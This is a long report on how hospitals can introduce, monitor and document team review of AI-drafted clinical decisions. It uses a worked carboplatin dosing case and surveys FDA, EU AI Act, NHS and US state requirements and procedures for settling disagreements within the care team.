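An alert can also succeed or fail because of how a hospital introduces it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI language model to check the record in the background while the clinician works. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one marks advice that the clinician may ignore, and a red one requires her to look at the warning before she continues.

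The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Physicians who later rated a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group.

Penda got this result by giving clinicians active support as well as the tool. This included colleagues who championed the tool, feedback on how each person responded to alerts, and recognition for using it well. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell from roughly 35–40 percent to about 20 percent. It stayed near 40 percent in the comparison group, where the software generated the warnings but didn't show them.

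That drop shows that clinicians followed the tool more often, which is not quite the same as safer care, since the AI decided what was red. The raters also judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. And Penda and OpenAI evaluated their own product. But three colours are a sensible way to manage clinicians' attention, because only red interrupts them and the yellow trigger can therefore be sensitive.

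The rollout is consistent with Bogner's (2026) review of AI decision support in practice, which lists peer endorsement and early attention to users' needs among the things that help, and a poor fit with how people work among the things that hinder.

### Testing a trigger silently, then on a small scale

Before launch, a hospital can run the trigger silently. The software applies it to real orders without alerting anyone, and a few reviewers check a sample of flagged and unflagged drafts. A month or two of this gives a first estimate of q for both groups. Reviewers who find a dangerous dose during the silent test still have to tell the treating team.

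Many hospitals would first have to set up somewhere to do this. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed outside vendors' AI, 92 percent had evaluated it, but only 44 percent of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment.

A silent test does not show how people will respond, so a pilot has to follow, perhaps with one drug on one ward. Pan and colleagues also advise starting with limited pilots and expanding in stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, adds that high-risk tools need a rollback plan set in advance. For a dosing tool, the plan would specify who may switch the tool off and how staff will calculate doses afterwards.

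### What to measure once it runs

Pan and colleagues suggest monitoring how often staff comply with triggers, override the AI or bypass a safeguard, how long decisions take, and how much burden clinicians report. The table adds measures of what the trigger finds and misses.

| Measure | Worked example | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 100 of 1,000 drafts | A sudden fall may come from a broken data feed, not safer drafts |
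| Yield (reviews that catch a harmful error) | About 17 of 100 | A fall may mean better drafts or tired reviewers |
| Missed cases | 16 of 900 unflagged drafts | A rise suggests that the AI makes new kinds of error |
| Bypasses | None assumed | A cluster at night may mean that no reviewer is on duty |
| Time from flag to decision | Depends on the drug | Longer waits increase D |
| Share of harmful errors flagged, by patient group | 60 percent overall | A low share in one group means that the trigger protects it less |

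Yield is the most practical of these because it equals q × r, so a hospital can use it without estimating q and r separately. If a hospital values an averted error at 20 staff hours and loses 0.75 staff hours to each review, it breaks even when 3.75 percent of reviews, or about one in 27, avert an error.

Missed cases are harder to count because nobody has reviewed them, but reviewing a random sample of unflagged drafts can show roughly how many there are. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach, rejects ad hoc review of conversations because clinicians are likely to miss important kinds of failure. It also rejects review of every message, because clinicians tire and make mistakes.

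The sample has to be large enough to show how many errors the trigger misses. If a pharmacist in the invented hospital recalculates 50 of the 900 unflagged doses each month, and 16 of the 900 contain a harmful error, there is a 40 percent chance that his monthly sample will include none of them. After six months he will have checked 300 doses and should have found about five errors. Even if he found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or nine missed errors a month.

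An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose that 10 of the 40 harmful errors concern patients over 75, and the trigger flags 3 of those 10 and 21 of the other 30. It flags 60 percent of all harmful errors, but the rate is 30 percent for patients over 75 and 70 percent for the rest. With so few errors a month, a hospital would have to combine most of a year's data before it could trust such a difference.

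Few hospitals seem to measure anything like this, though the evidence is thin. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check which systems it covered. The finding doesn't fully support his conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, because the studies may have left out monitoring that the hospitals did carry out.

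A better-documented review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline among them offered limited advice on which measures and statistics to use. Hospitals that want to monitor a trigger will therefore have to work out much of the method themselves.

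### When to tighten, loosen or retire a trigger

Tightening a trigger here means flagging more cases, and loosening it means flagging fewer. A hospital should make either change for each condition separately, because a good average yield can hide a condition that leads to many reviews but catches few errors. Suppose that over six months the condition "GFR more than 7 days old" leads to 240 reviews that catch 4 errors, while "GFR differs by 20 percent or more" leads to 180 reviews that catch 60. The yields are 1.7 and 33 percent. If the break-even point is 3.75 percent, the hospital should consider allowing a GFR to be up to 14 days old and should leave the other condition unchanged.

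A low yield justifies loosening the trigger only if the reviewers are still reviewing carefully. The hospital can test this by having someone else check a few drafts that the team has approved. If that person finds errors, the drafts are no safer than before, and the team needs fewer cases or more time.

The evidence for tightening a trigger comes from the random sample. In the worked example, reviewing unflagged drafts would catch an error about 1.2 percent of the time. That rate is below break-even if averting an error is worth 20 staff hours, but above it if averting one is worth 100, as it might be for chemotherapy. A hospital should also tighten its triggers after a model update or a change in its patients, until it has new figures. After a single serious miss, it should look more closely at similar cases but not necessarily add a rule, because rules added after every incident are a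 common source of alert fatigue.

ClinGuard would start the process automatically. When clinicians override a trigger more often than a set limit, the hospital adjusts the threshold silently and puts the trigger back into use only after clinicians have reviewed the result. This review is essential because clinicians who override alerts out of haste would otherwise cause the system to alert them less often.

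*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* treats changed thresholds and growing agreement between automated and human ratings as signs that an organisation is learning from its reviews. But agreement also grows when human raters start copying the automated ratings, so it is reassuring only if they work without seeing those ratings.

The American Medical Association takes a similar view of AI agents in a non-binding framework from October. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance, with oversight changing as the evidence and the risk change. This allows for less review as well as more, so a tool that has gone a year without a harmful error in a well-sampled task warrants a less sensitive trigger.

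A hospital can retire a trigger when its cause is gone. If the vendor changes the software so that it always uses the latest GFR, the comparison with older values should stop finding anything. The hospital can then stop the reviews but keep the check running in the background, which takes almost no effort and would reveal the fault if an update brought it back. If a trigger finds so many errors that staff are sick of it, the hospital should withdraw the AI tool, not retire the trigger.

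### A quiet trigger

The carboplatin patient is due for his second dose four weeks after the first. His kidneys have recovered somewhat, and a test from three days ago shows a GFR of 52. The AI uses the right value this time and drafts a dose of 5 × (52 + 25) = 385 mg. The pharmacist calculates the same dose without having seen the draft. The GFR is recent, above 45, and only 16 percent higher than at the last cycle, so the case meets none of the conditions for a team review.

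The order is in that month's random sample of unflagged drafts, which a second pharmacist checks before anyone prepares the drug. She reads the whole record instead of just recalculating the dose. In the third week after treatment, the patient's platelets fell far below normal, which is a common reason to lower the next dose. The AI and the first pharmacist had both kept the target AUC of 5 from the previous cycle.

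The written rule has no condition about blood counts because nobody thought of one. The pharmacy proposes adding one, but first tests it on last year's carboplatin orders to see how many more reviews it would cause. Meanwhile, the second pharmacist puts the order on hold, and the oncologist has to decide whether to lower the target.

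## What must be written down, and what do regulators require?

A hospital that runs team safety reviews needs a policy that sets the triggers, an entry in the patient's chart and an audit log. Regulators in the US, the EU and England require parts of these records, but none of the rules described here requires several professions to review an AI-assisted clinical decision together. The hospital therefore has to design most of the record itself and keep it short enough that busy people fill it in honestly.

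### Three records for three readers

A manager or inspector reads the trigger policy to find out what should happen. The clinician on the next shift reads the chart and has perhaps half a minute to learn what the patient is getting and why. Someone investigating an error reads the audit log, possibly years later. The log can be long because software writes nearly all of it.

| Subject | Trigger policy | Chart entry | Audit log |
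|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Tools and tasks the policy covers | Name and version | Name, version, settings and instructions given to the model |
| Inputs | Maximum age of each required value | The values that mattered, with dates | Every value the AI used, with its source and date |
| Output | Who may see it, and when | The recommendation in one line | The exact output, who opened it and when |
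| Trigger | Conditions, thresholds and the reasons for them | The condition the case met | The condition, the policy version, and the times of hold and release |
| Reviewers | Professions needed, and who stands in at night | Each reviewer's name, profession, view and time | Exact time of each view, and whether that person had opened the draft |
| Decision | Who decides, and how staff raise an objection | The decision and its reason, signed by the physician | Time of signature and any later change |
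| Patient | What staff tell patients about AI | What they told this patient | Consent or refusal, where the law requires consent |
| Retrospective review | When staff may use it, and the deadline | Date, and anything that changes the patient's care | Participants, times and a link to any safety report |

The policy needs a version number and a date, because an investigator has to judge a decision by the rule in force that day. The AI's version needs recording for the same reason. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises organisations in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to record which AI tools and versions were in use at a given time. Zitu and colleagues would also record the versions of the prompts, guidelines and reference sources. These records are worth keeping because an unchanged model can draft a different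 dose if someone has replaced the protocol it looks up.

NHS Resolution also asks for the reasons for following an AI recommendation, as well as for overriding one. If the software requires a reason only for overrides, the record will contain no reason in the cases where automation bias caused harm.

### The carboplatin record

The pharmacist who has put the second carboplatin order on hold opens the chart to see how the team chose a target AUC of 5. She finds the entry for the first cycle.

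| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Carboplatin dose, first cycle |
| AI tool | Hospital dosing assistant, version 4.2 |
| AI inputs | Target AUC 5; GFR 90, dated 12 January |
| AI output | 575 mg, drafted 4 May |
| Trigger met | Latest GFR is 45 (1 May): at the limit, and more than 20 percent from the draft's value |
| Pharmacist, 4 May, 10:20 | 350 mg, from the GFR of 45. Another clinic has prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Draft not seen. |
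| Nurse, 4 May, 10:35 | Little urine since yesterday; vomiting and hardly drinking for two days. No chemotherapy today unless someone can explain this. Draft not seen. |
| Oncologist, 4 May, 10:40 | 575 mg. Draft seen. |
| Kidney specialist, 4 May, 11:30 | Stop the painkiller, give fluids, repeat the GFR. |
| Further checks, 6 May, 9:15 | Repeat GFR 45. Two pharmacists separately calculate 350 mg. Nurse: well enough for treatment. |
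| Physician's decision, 6 May, 9:40 | Override. 350 mg at AUC 5, two days later than planned. |
| Reason | The draft used an outdated GFR. The repeat test confirmed 45 after fluids. |
| Reason code | Outdated input |
| Patient | Knows that an AI drafted the first dose and that the team replaced it. |
| Retrospective review | None; the team met before treatment. |

Software can fill in the first five rows, which leaves each reviewer a sentence or two to write.

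The audit log for the same morning, unlike the chart, records that the oncologist opened the draft at 9:02 and had not opened the laboratory results when she entered 575 mg. This information is useful to whoever redesigns the screen but embarrassing for her, so the hospital should decide beforehand who may read the log and for what purpose. Pan and colleagues recommend classifying errors non-punitively by source, such as interface design, human factors, a mismatch between data and workflow, or model failure. The carboplatin error was mainly a mismatch between data and workflow, since the model's arithmetic was right.

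The pharmacist learns from the entry why the team rejected 575 mg. She still doesn't know whether the oncologist meant to keep the target at 5 if the patient's blood counts fell, because the form had no place for that. A "Reconsider if" field would have taken ten seconds to fill in and helped her more than most of the other fields.

The row about the patient can follow a short script. For consequential recommendations, Pan and colleagues want physicians to tell the patient that AI supported the analysis, that the physician reviewed the output, that uncertainty or alternatives remain, and that the patient may ask questions or, where law and ethics allow, decline the use of AI. For an AI-written summary, they consider a brief mention enough.

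### Reason codes

A written reason is good for explaining one case but hard to count across a thousand. Zitu and colleagues therefore propose short reason codes for oncology pharmacists who review side effects that an AI has found in patients' notes. The pharmacist accepts, changes or dismisses each suggestion and picks a code. Their examples are:

- **Not active.** The patient had the side effect once but no longer has it.
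- **Wrong grade.** The AI misjudged how severe it is on the standard scale for cancer treatment.
- **Not drug-related.** The patient is vomiting because of an infection, say, and not because of carboplatin.
- **Insufficient evidence.** The notes don't support the suggestion.
- **Conflicts with local protocol.** The AI proposes an action that the hospital's own rules exclude.

They would then map the codes to four kinds of AI error: a wrong fact, a misapplied rule, a temporal error (such as treating an old event as current) and a hallucination (something the model made up). They don't say which code belongs to which error, and the match can't be exact. "Not active" usually points to a temporal error, but "wrong grade" could come from a wrong fact or a misapplied rule. "Insufficient evidence" may mean that the model made something up, or just that a colleague's note had too little detail.

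These codes were made for side effects, so a hospital whose AI drafts doses needs others. "Outdated input", "missing input", "wrong protocol" and "patient's condition changed" would cover many cases. The last may not describe an AI error, and a hospital that counts such overrides as model failures will try to fix the wrong thing.

The codes are a proposal, and Zitu and colleagues report no test of them. Hurried staff may pick whatever is at the top of the list. For high-alert medications, the hospital could require one sentence as well as the code. Repeated use of the same code is also useful for monitoring the trigger, but only if staff chose it with some care.

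### RECORDS

Medical Protection, a membership organisation that supports doctors facing complaints and claims, published a simpler scheme in October 2025. Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out seven items for one clinician to document, with the initials RECORDS:

| Item | What the clinician writes |
|---|---|
| Record | The AI system's name and version, and how and when she used it |
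| Evaluate | What she used it for |
| Compare | How its output fits the clinical signs, history and test results |
| Oversight | Confirmation that she has reviewed all the relevant information |
| Rationale | Her clinical reasoning |
| Document | The AI's role and limitations, and that she has discussed them with the patient |
| Safety | What she did to protect the patient from foreseeable harm |

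"Compare" is the item most likely to have helped the oncologist, because she would have had to open the test results to compare the dose with them. "Oversight" is the weakest item, since she didn't know a newer GFR existed and would have confirmed in good faith that she had reviewed everything relevant.

Raj Rattan, who created the scheme, points out in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025) that stress, fatigue and anchoring affect experienced clinicians too, and warns against treating the person who signs off as the ultimate safeguard. He still considers clinicians essential at present, partly because AI systems remain fragile and can't fully understand a patient's values.

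RECORDS has no item for a review trigger or for the views of other professions. Medical Protection comes closer in the companion checklist, INFORMED, which asks the clinician to note how any second opinion influenced the final decision and to log each use of AI for later audit. A hospital could use RECORDS for ordinary AI-assisted decisions and add rows for the trigger and the reviewers when a case goes to a team.

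### How records go wrong

A clinician could write "I have reviewed the AI recommendation and agree" for any patient, so the sentence is not evidence that anyone reviewed this patient's case. Pan and colleagues want free-text fields that draw out clinical detail and discourage stock phrases. A question with a factual answer probably works better than an empty box. If the oncologist has to answer "Which GFR did you use, and from what date?", she either looks it up or copies "90, 12 January" from the draft, and copying the date may at least make her hesitate. However, a language model can write a specific and convincing rationale in a second, so hospitals should switch off AI drafting in the attestation field.

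Copied text makes one opinion look like several. If the nurse pastes the pharmacist's note and adds her initials, a later reader will assume that two people checked the dose. Pan and colleagues also want the interface to discourage reviewers from copying rationales word for word. The software can lock each reviewer's opinion before showing them anyone else's, and flag text that matches an earlier entry or the AI's output. It can also fetch laboratory values and their dates from the laboratory system, so reviewers don't have to copy them from earlier notes.

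Documentation adds 25 staff hours a month to the 75 that reviews already take in the hypothetical hospital, assuming 100 team reviews a month and five minutes of writing per review for each of three reviewers. Each review then takes one staff hour instead of 0.75. If the hospital values an averted error at 20 staff hours, 5 percent of reviews must avert one to justify the time, up from 3.75 percent. Pan and colleagues would limit the extra work by reserving explicit attestation and mandatory pauses for higher-risk decisions, and would have the institution protect time for the reviews. Filling in the factual rows automatically also helps.

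The last problem is that staff don't know who will read their notes. A nurse who expects a lawyer to quote her may write "no concerns" when she has some. In the US, a patient's lawyer can normally obtain the chart. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain analyses that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation, but not the medical record. State laws on confidential peer review vary. A review before treatment is part of the patient's care, so its notes will be hard to keep out of court, while a retrospective review meant for learning has a better chance of protection.

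Hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by separating the two kinds of writing. The facts, each reviewer's view and the decision go in the chart. The analysis of why the software picked an old GFR goes into the patient safety system, after a lawyer has confirmed how to set that system up. The separation must not be used to hide dissent. A nurse's objection, for example, belongs in the chart because the next nurse needs to read it.

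### The FDA's guidance: not binding

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this binding law but creates no legal duties itself. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from earlier that month.

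To avoid regulation as a device, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss. It must also support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device under the agency's oversight, but a hospital may still be able to use it.

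The fourth criterion applies most directly to the carboplatin draft. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should identify missing, corrupted or unexpected data, and the inputs should not omit material information. A draft that displayed "GFR 90, 12 January" beside the dose would meet some of these recommendations, but the tool left out the later result of 45, which is surely material.

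"Independently" has a weaker meaning here than in a team safety review. The agency wants the physician to be able to examine the reasons for the AI's answer and use her own judgment, but she may read the answer first.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The FDA also treats predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device function, but it does not intend to enforce device rules against a similar tool that predicts future risk without that short deadline. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*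 (2026), the agency still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical. A first heparin dose for a suspected clot in the lung probably counts, while the carboplatin dose almost certainly doesn't because it could wait two days.

It is uncertain whether the dosing tool is a device. A single finished dose looks like a specific treatment output, which would fail the third criterion. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Its chemotherapy examples cover which drug to give, not how much. A hospital should ask the vendor which position it takes and why.

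### The EU AI Act: binding, with later dates

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A tool that drafts chemotherapy doses would probably count as high-risk, because EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. It doesn't require a hospital to record what the pharmacist and the nurse thought, so it covers only the machine's part of the audit log.

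Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since planted errors misled even the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

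Article 26 applies to deployers, here the hospital. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Using an outdated GFR is at least arguably a breach of that duty. The hospital must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

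Six months is far too short a time to keep AI logs about a cancer drug. NHS Resolution notes that, depending on the AI device, it may be unclear for several years whether harm has occurred. Subject to data protection law, a hospital would do better to keep the log entries about a treatment for as long as it keeps the patient's chart.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A hospital that buys a dosing tool now will probably still be using it then, so it should ask for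 exportable logs in the contract.

### Accreditation in the US: voluntary

In September 2025, Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance recommends a governance structure, regular monitoring and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. It advises hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to use existing quality and safety structures where they can. It also says a monitoring policy should include making sure that AI tools rely on up-to-date data, which applies directly to the carboplatin error.

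The guidance is vaguer about patients. Hospitals should notify them "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary, objects that this wording doesn't settle hard questions, such as whether every radiology report needs a disclaimer. It adds that compliance will plausibly require substantial new investment, a particular worry for small hospitals.

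In June 2026 Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance (DHInsights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). CHAI had released governance playbooks the week before, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification assesses an organisation's governance and does not evaluate individual AI products or uses, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A hospital with an excellent committee may therefore be certified and still have no review trigger for chemotherapy doses.

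### The NHS in England: a binding safety standard

DCB0160 is the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation deploys health software. It has legal force in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. Under DCB0160, the organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The organisation also keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

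For the dosing tool, one line of the hazard log might read: "The tool drafts a dose from an outdated GFR. Possible effect: overdose. Control: a pharmacist looks up the latest GFR before preparation." Team review could therefore become part of the safety case, and a hospital that relies on it as a control has to show that the reviews take place. But the standard lets the hospital choose its controls, and it could choose a red warning on the screen instead.

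### State laws in the US: binding, mostly about disclosure

Texas has one of the more direct rules. Since September 2025, its Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, to review the AI-created records according to the state medical board's standards and to tell patients that they use AI. A separate law, House Bill 149, has required healthcare providers since January 2026 to disclose the use of AI in a service or treatment, with extra time in emergencies.

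Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required messages to patients that are written by generative AI and contain clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. This exemption is sensible for busy clinics, but it depends on a review whose quality the statute doesn't define.

These laws require a practitioner to review the AI's output and, in many cases, to tell the patient that AI was used. They don't require anything like the carboplatin record, with its input dates and separate views. Other states have their own rules, and legislatures amend them often, so a hospital group that works across state lines needs local legal advice.

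### A law that does require two people

The EU AI Act contains a rare legal rule requiring review by more than one person, though not in medicine. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify them. EU or national law may waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

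Hospitals could borrow much of this wording for a trigger policy. It requires that no action be taken until the check is complete, that verification be separate and that names be logged. But it doesn't require the people verifying to come from different professions or to have different information.

The nearest equivalent in the running case is still ASCO's chemotherapy standard, which has two clinicians check each dose before it is given. This is a professional standard, not a statute. A hospital that wants the pharmacist, nurse and physician to review an AI's draft together has to write that requirement into its own policy. It should promise only the reviews it can staff at night and on weekends, because an investigator or a court may later compare the policy with the log.

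## Who decides when the physician, pharmacist, nurse and specialist disagree?

The physician chooses the treatment after hearing from the rest of the team, but the patient may refuse it, the pharmacist may decline to dispense it, and the nurse may decline to give it. A hospital therefore needs an agreed procedure for cases in which the team still disagrees after a review.

### What final authority covers

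Besides hearing the objections, the physician has to give her reasons in the record and answer for the choice afterwards.

The carboplatin patient's second dose is an example of a disagreement resolved well. One pharmacist would lower the target AUC to 4 because the patient's platelets fell so far after the first dose. With a GFR of 52, the dose would be 4 × (52 + 25) = 308 mg. The other would stay at 5 and give 385 mg, because the platelets have since recovered and a smaller dose may do less against the tumour. Both targets are within the range that Pfizer describes as most appropriate, so no laboratory result can settle the question. The oncologist chooses 4 and writes that another collapse in platelets would set the treatment back more than a smaller dose would. The pharmacist who preferred 385 mg willingly prepares 308 mg because he considers it safe.

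The physician's authority does not extend to facts. She may choose between targets of 4 and 5, but she can't decide that the GFR is 90 when the laboratory reports 45. Many disagreements mix a question of fact with a question of judgment, and separating the two is often a large part of resolving them.

*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) describes a similar role for physicians, who integrate the evidence, deal with uncertainty, balance competing risks, and decide based on the patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. It also calls for physicians to help determine which work other care team members can safely support, but it doesn't explain what should happen when one of those colleagues objects.

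### Who may refuse, and what a refusal does

A competent adult may refuse treatment however good the team's reasons are. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court assumed that the Constitution protects a competent person's right to refuse even life-saving food and fluids. The carboplatin patient may also refuse in part, for example by asking to wait a week, but he can't demand a dose that his physician considers unsafe.

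Pharmacists sometimes have a duty to refuse. Under California's pharmacy regulations, a pharmacist may not compound or dispense a prescription that contains a significant error, omission, irregularity, uncertainty or ambiguity, and must contact the prescriber. A pharmacist who prepared an overdose could be breaking this rule even if the oncologist insisted on the dose.

Nurses have similar duties. The Texas Board of Nursing requires nurses to clarify any order they have reason to believe is inaccurate, ineffective or contraindicated, and to notify the prescriber if they decide not to give the drug. Texas law also protects nurses from retaliation for certain refusals. Other states and countries word these duties differently, so hospitals should check their local rules.

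*Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company*, a 1962 Louisiana case, shows why a nurse who doubts an order has to reach the physician who wrote it. A physician ordered three cubic centimetres of a heart drug for a baby and did not write that he meant the oral form. The nurse had doubts and asked two other physicians on the ward, who assumed that the prescriber had meant what he wrote. Nobody asked the prescriber himself, and the nurse injected the drug. The baby died, and the court found both the nurse and the prescriber negligent.

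| Person | May decide | May refuse | May not do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to accept an offered treatment | Any treatment | Require a treatment the physician judges unsafe |
| Physician | Which treatment to offer and order | To order what she judges unsafe | Make others carry out an order |
| Pharmacist | Whether he can safely dispense | To prepare or dispense the drug | Dispense a different dose without a new order or an agreed protocol |
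| Nurse | Whether she can safely give the drug now | To give it | Change the order |
| Consulting specialist | What to advise | To carry out a procedure himself | Overrule the treating physician, unless hospital policy requires his approval |

Pharmacists and nurses thus control their own actions but not the choice of treatment. If the pharmacist declines to prepare 575 mg, the patient gets no dose, not even 350 mg, until someone writes a new order. That delay is acceptable if the drug can wait, but dangerous if the patient needs it urgently. A colleague who refuses must therefore tell the physician at once, explain the danger and keep caring for the patient.

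Refusals will sometimes be wrong. If a pharmacist and a nurse each wrongly refuse 2 percent of correct orders, for unrelated reasons, together they will stop about 4 percent. A hospital can tolerate this if a refusal leads to a quick recheck, but hardly if it leads to cancelled treatment. A refusal should also rest on a safety concern. A pharmacist who would merely have chosen a different safe dose should note that preference and prepare the dose ordered.

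### A path for disagreement

The following path starts when a review ends without agreement. The order stays on hold until the team has finished the fourth step.

1. **Restate the concern.** The person who objects names the harm, the figure and its source, and what would change their mind. "I'm not comfortable with this" gives the physician nothing to check.
2. **Seek the missing fact.** The team asks which fact would settle the matter and obtains it, whether that is a blood test, a weight or a call to another clinic.
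3. **Call a second specialist.** The specialist reads the original results and gives a view before hearing who wants what.
4. **Go to a named senior person.** The policy names this person by role, with a deputy for nights, and anyone on the team may call them.
5. **Record the dissent.** The chart shows who disagreed, why, and what the physician decided.

Through its team-training programme, TeamSTEPPS, AHRQ teaches something close to the first and fourth steps. Under its two-challenge rule, a team member whose concern is ignored voices it a second time, and takes it to a supervisor if the answer is still unacceptable. The first step also requires nurses to explain their reasoning, which Jones and colleagues found nurses rarely do when they call for help.

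*AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, sets out minimum expectations for clinical AI, including a defined escalation path for cases where the AI's output conflicts with the clinical picture. A hospital should use the same path for conflicts between colleagues, because it may be unclear at first whether a disagreement is with the AI or with a colleague. For example, a pharmacist who objects to an AI-drafted dose is disagreeing with the software, and with the oncologist only if the oncologist has adopted the draft.

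The senior person can't force a pharmacist or nurse to act against their professional judgment, because that would make the right to refuse meaningless. The senior person can instead require a further opinion, find another qualified colleague who is willing to act after hearing the objection, or transfer the patient to another physician. Asking one pharmacist after another until one agrees, without mentioning the first refusal, should count as bypassing the safeguard.

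If the patient can't wait, the team can often start with what everyone accepts as safe. If they disagree over whether to give 4,800 or 6,800 units of heparin, the physician can give 4,800 now and add more if the patient needs it. This way, nobody has to accept a dose they think is dangerous, as they might if the team split the difference.

The path comes from general patient-safety practice, not from trials of AI-drafted orders. Its weakest point is probably the fourth step at night, when a junior nurse has to decide whether to wake a department head.

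### When the oncologist insists on 575 mg

Suppose on 6 May, after the fluids and the repeat test, the oncologist had still wanted to give the first dose as drafted. She accepts that the laboratory reported a GFR of 45. But the laboratory estimates GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The patient is muscular, so the estimate may be too low. His tumour is growing, and she fears 350 mg will do too little.

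This is a reasonable argument, and the pharmacist should take it seriously. He restates his concern in figures, pointing out that 575 mg gives an AUC of 8.2 at a GFR of 45, and she asked for 5. When he asks what she thinks the true GFR is, she says perhaps 60. The dose would then be 5 × (60 + 25) = 425 mg, so even her own estimate does not support 575 mg.

The missing fact is a direct measurement of GFR. Getting it delays the order by another day, and the result is 50. The oncologist was right that the estimate was too low, and the dose for her target rises to 375 mg. At this GFR, 575 mg would give an AUC of 575 ÷ 75, or about 7.7.

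She now argues that the cancer is aggressive enough to justify the higher exposure, which is a question of judgment that the pharmacist can't answer with another calculation. But she would have to order it openly, with a target of 7.7 instead of 5. That would be an exception order under ASCO's standards, which this hospital requires a second practitioner to authorise.

A second oncologist reads the history and the measured GFR and recommends a target of 5. After hearing her reasons, he still sees a clear risk to the patient's blood counts and little evidence of extra benefit, so he won't authorise the order. The pharmacist declines to prepare 575 mg, and the nurse says she would not give it. The pharmacist then calls the chief of oncology, whom the policy names for such cases.

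The chief upholds the need for a second authorisation and offers to transfer the patient if the oncologist doesn't want to treat him at a lower dose. The oncologist tells the patient that his doctors disagreed about the dose and why, and he says he would rather not take the higher risk. The oncologist orders 375 mg and records her dissent in the chart, with a sentence explaining why she would have preferred a higher dose.

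If the second oncologist had known of a good trial supporting the higher exposure in this cancer, he might have authorised it. The pharmacist could then have changed his mind, or handed over to a colleague who had read both the trial and his objection.

### Who should have the last word over the AI?

Among the professional bodies, the AMA claims the broadest authority for physicians. Its policy requires a "qualified human" to intervene at specified points in clinical decisions influenced by AI. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI, which excludes pharmacists and nurses, even those who are good at catching errors. A strict reading also excludes a junior physician who can't work out a carboplatin dose without the software. This is a useful test of competence, but many hospitals would struggle to meet it on a night shift.

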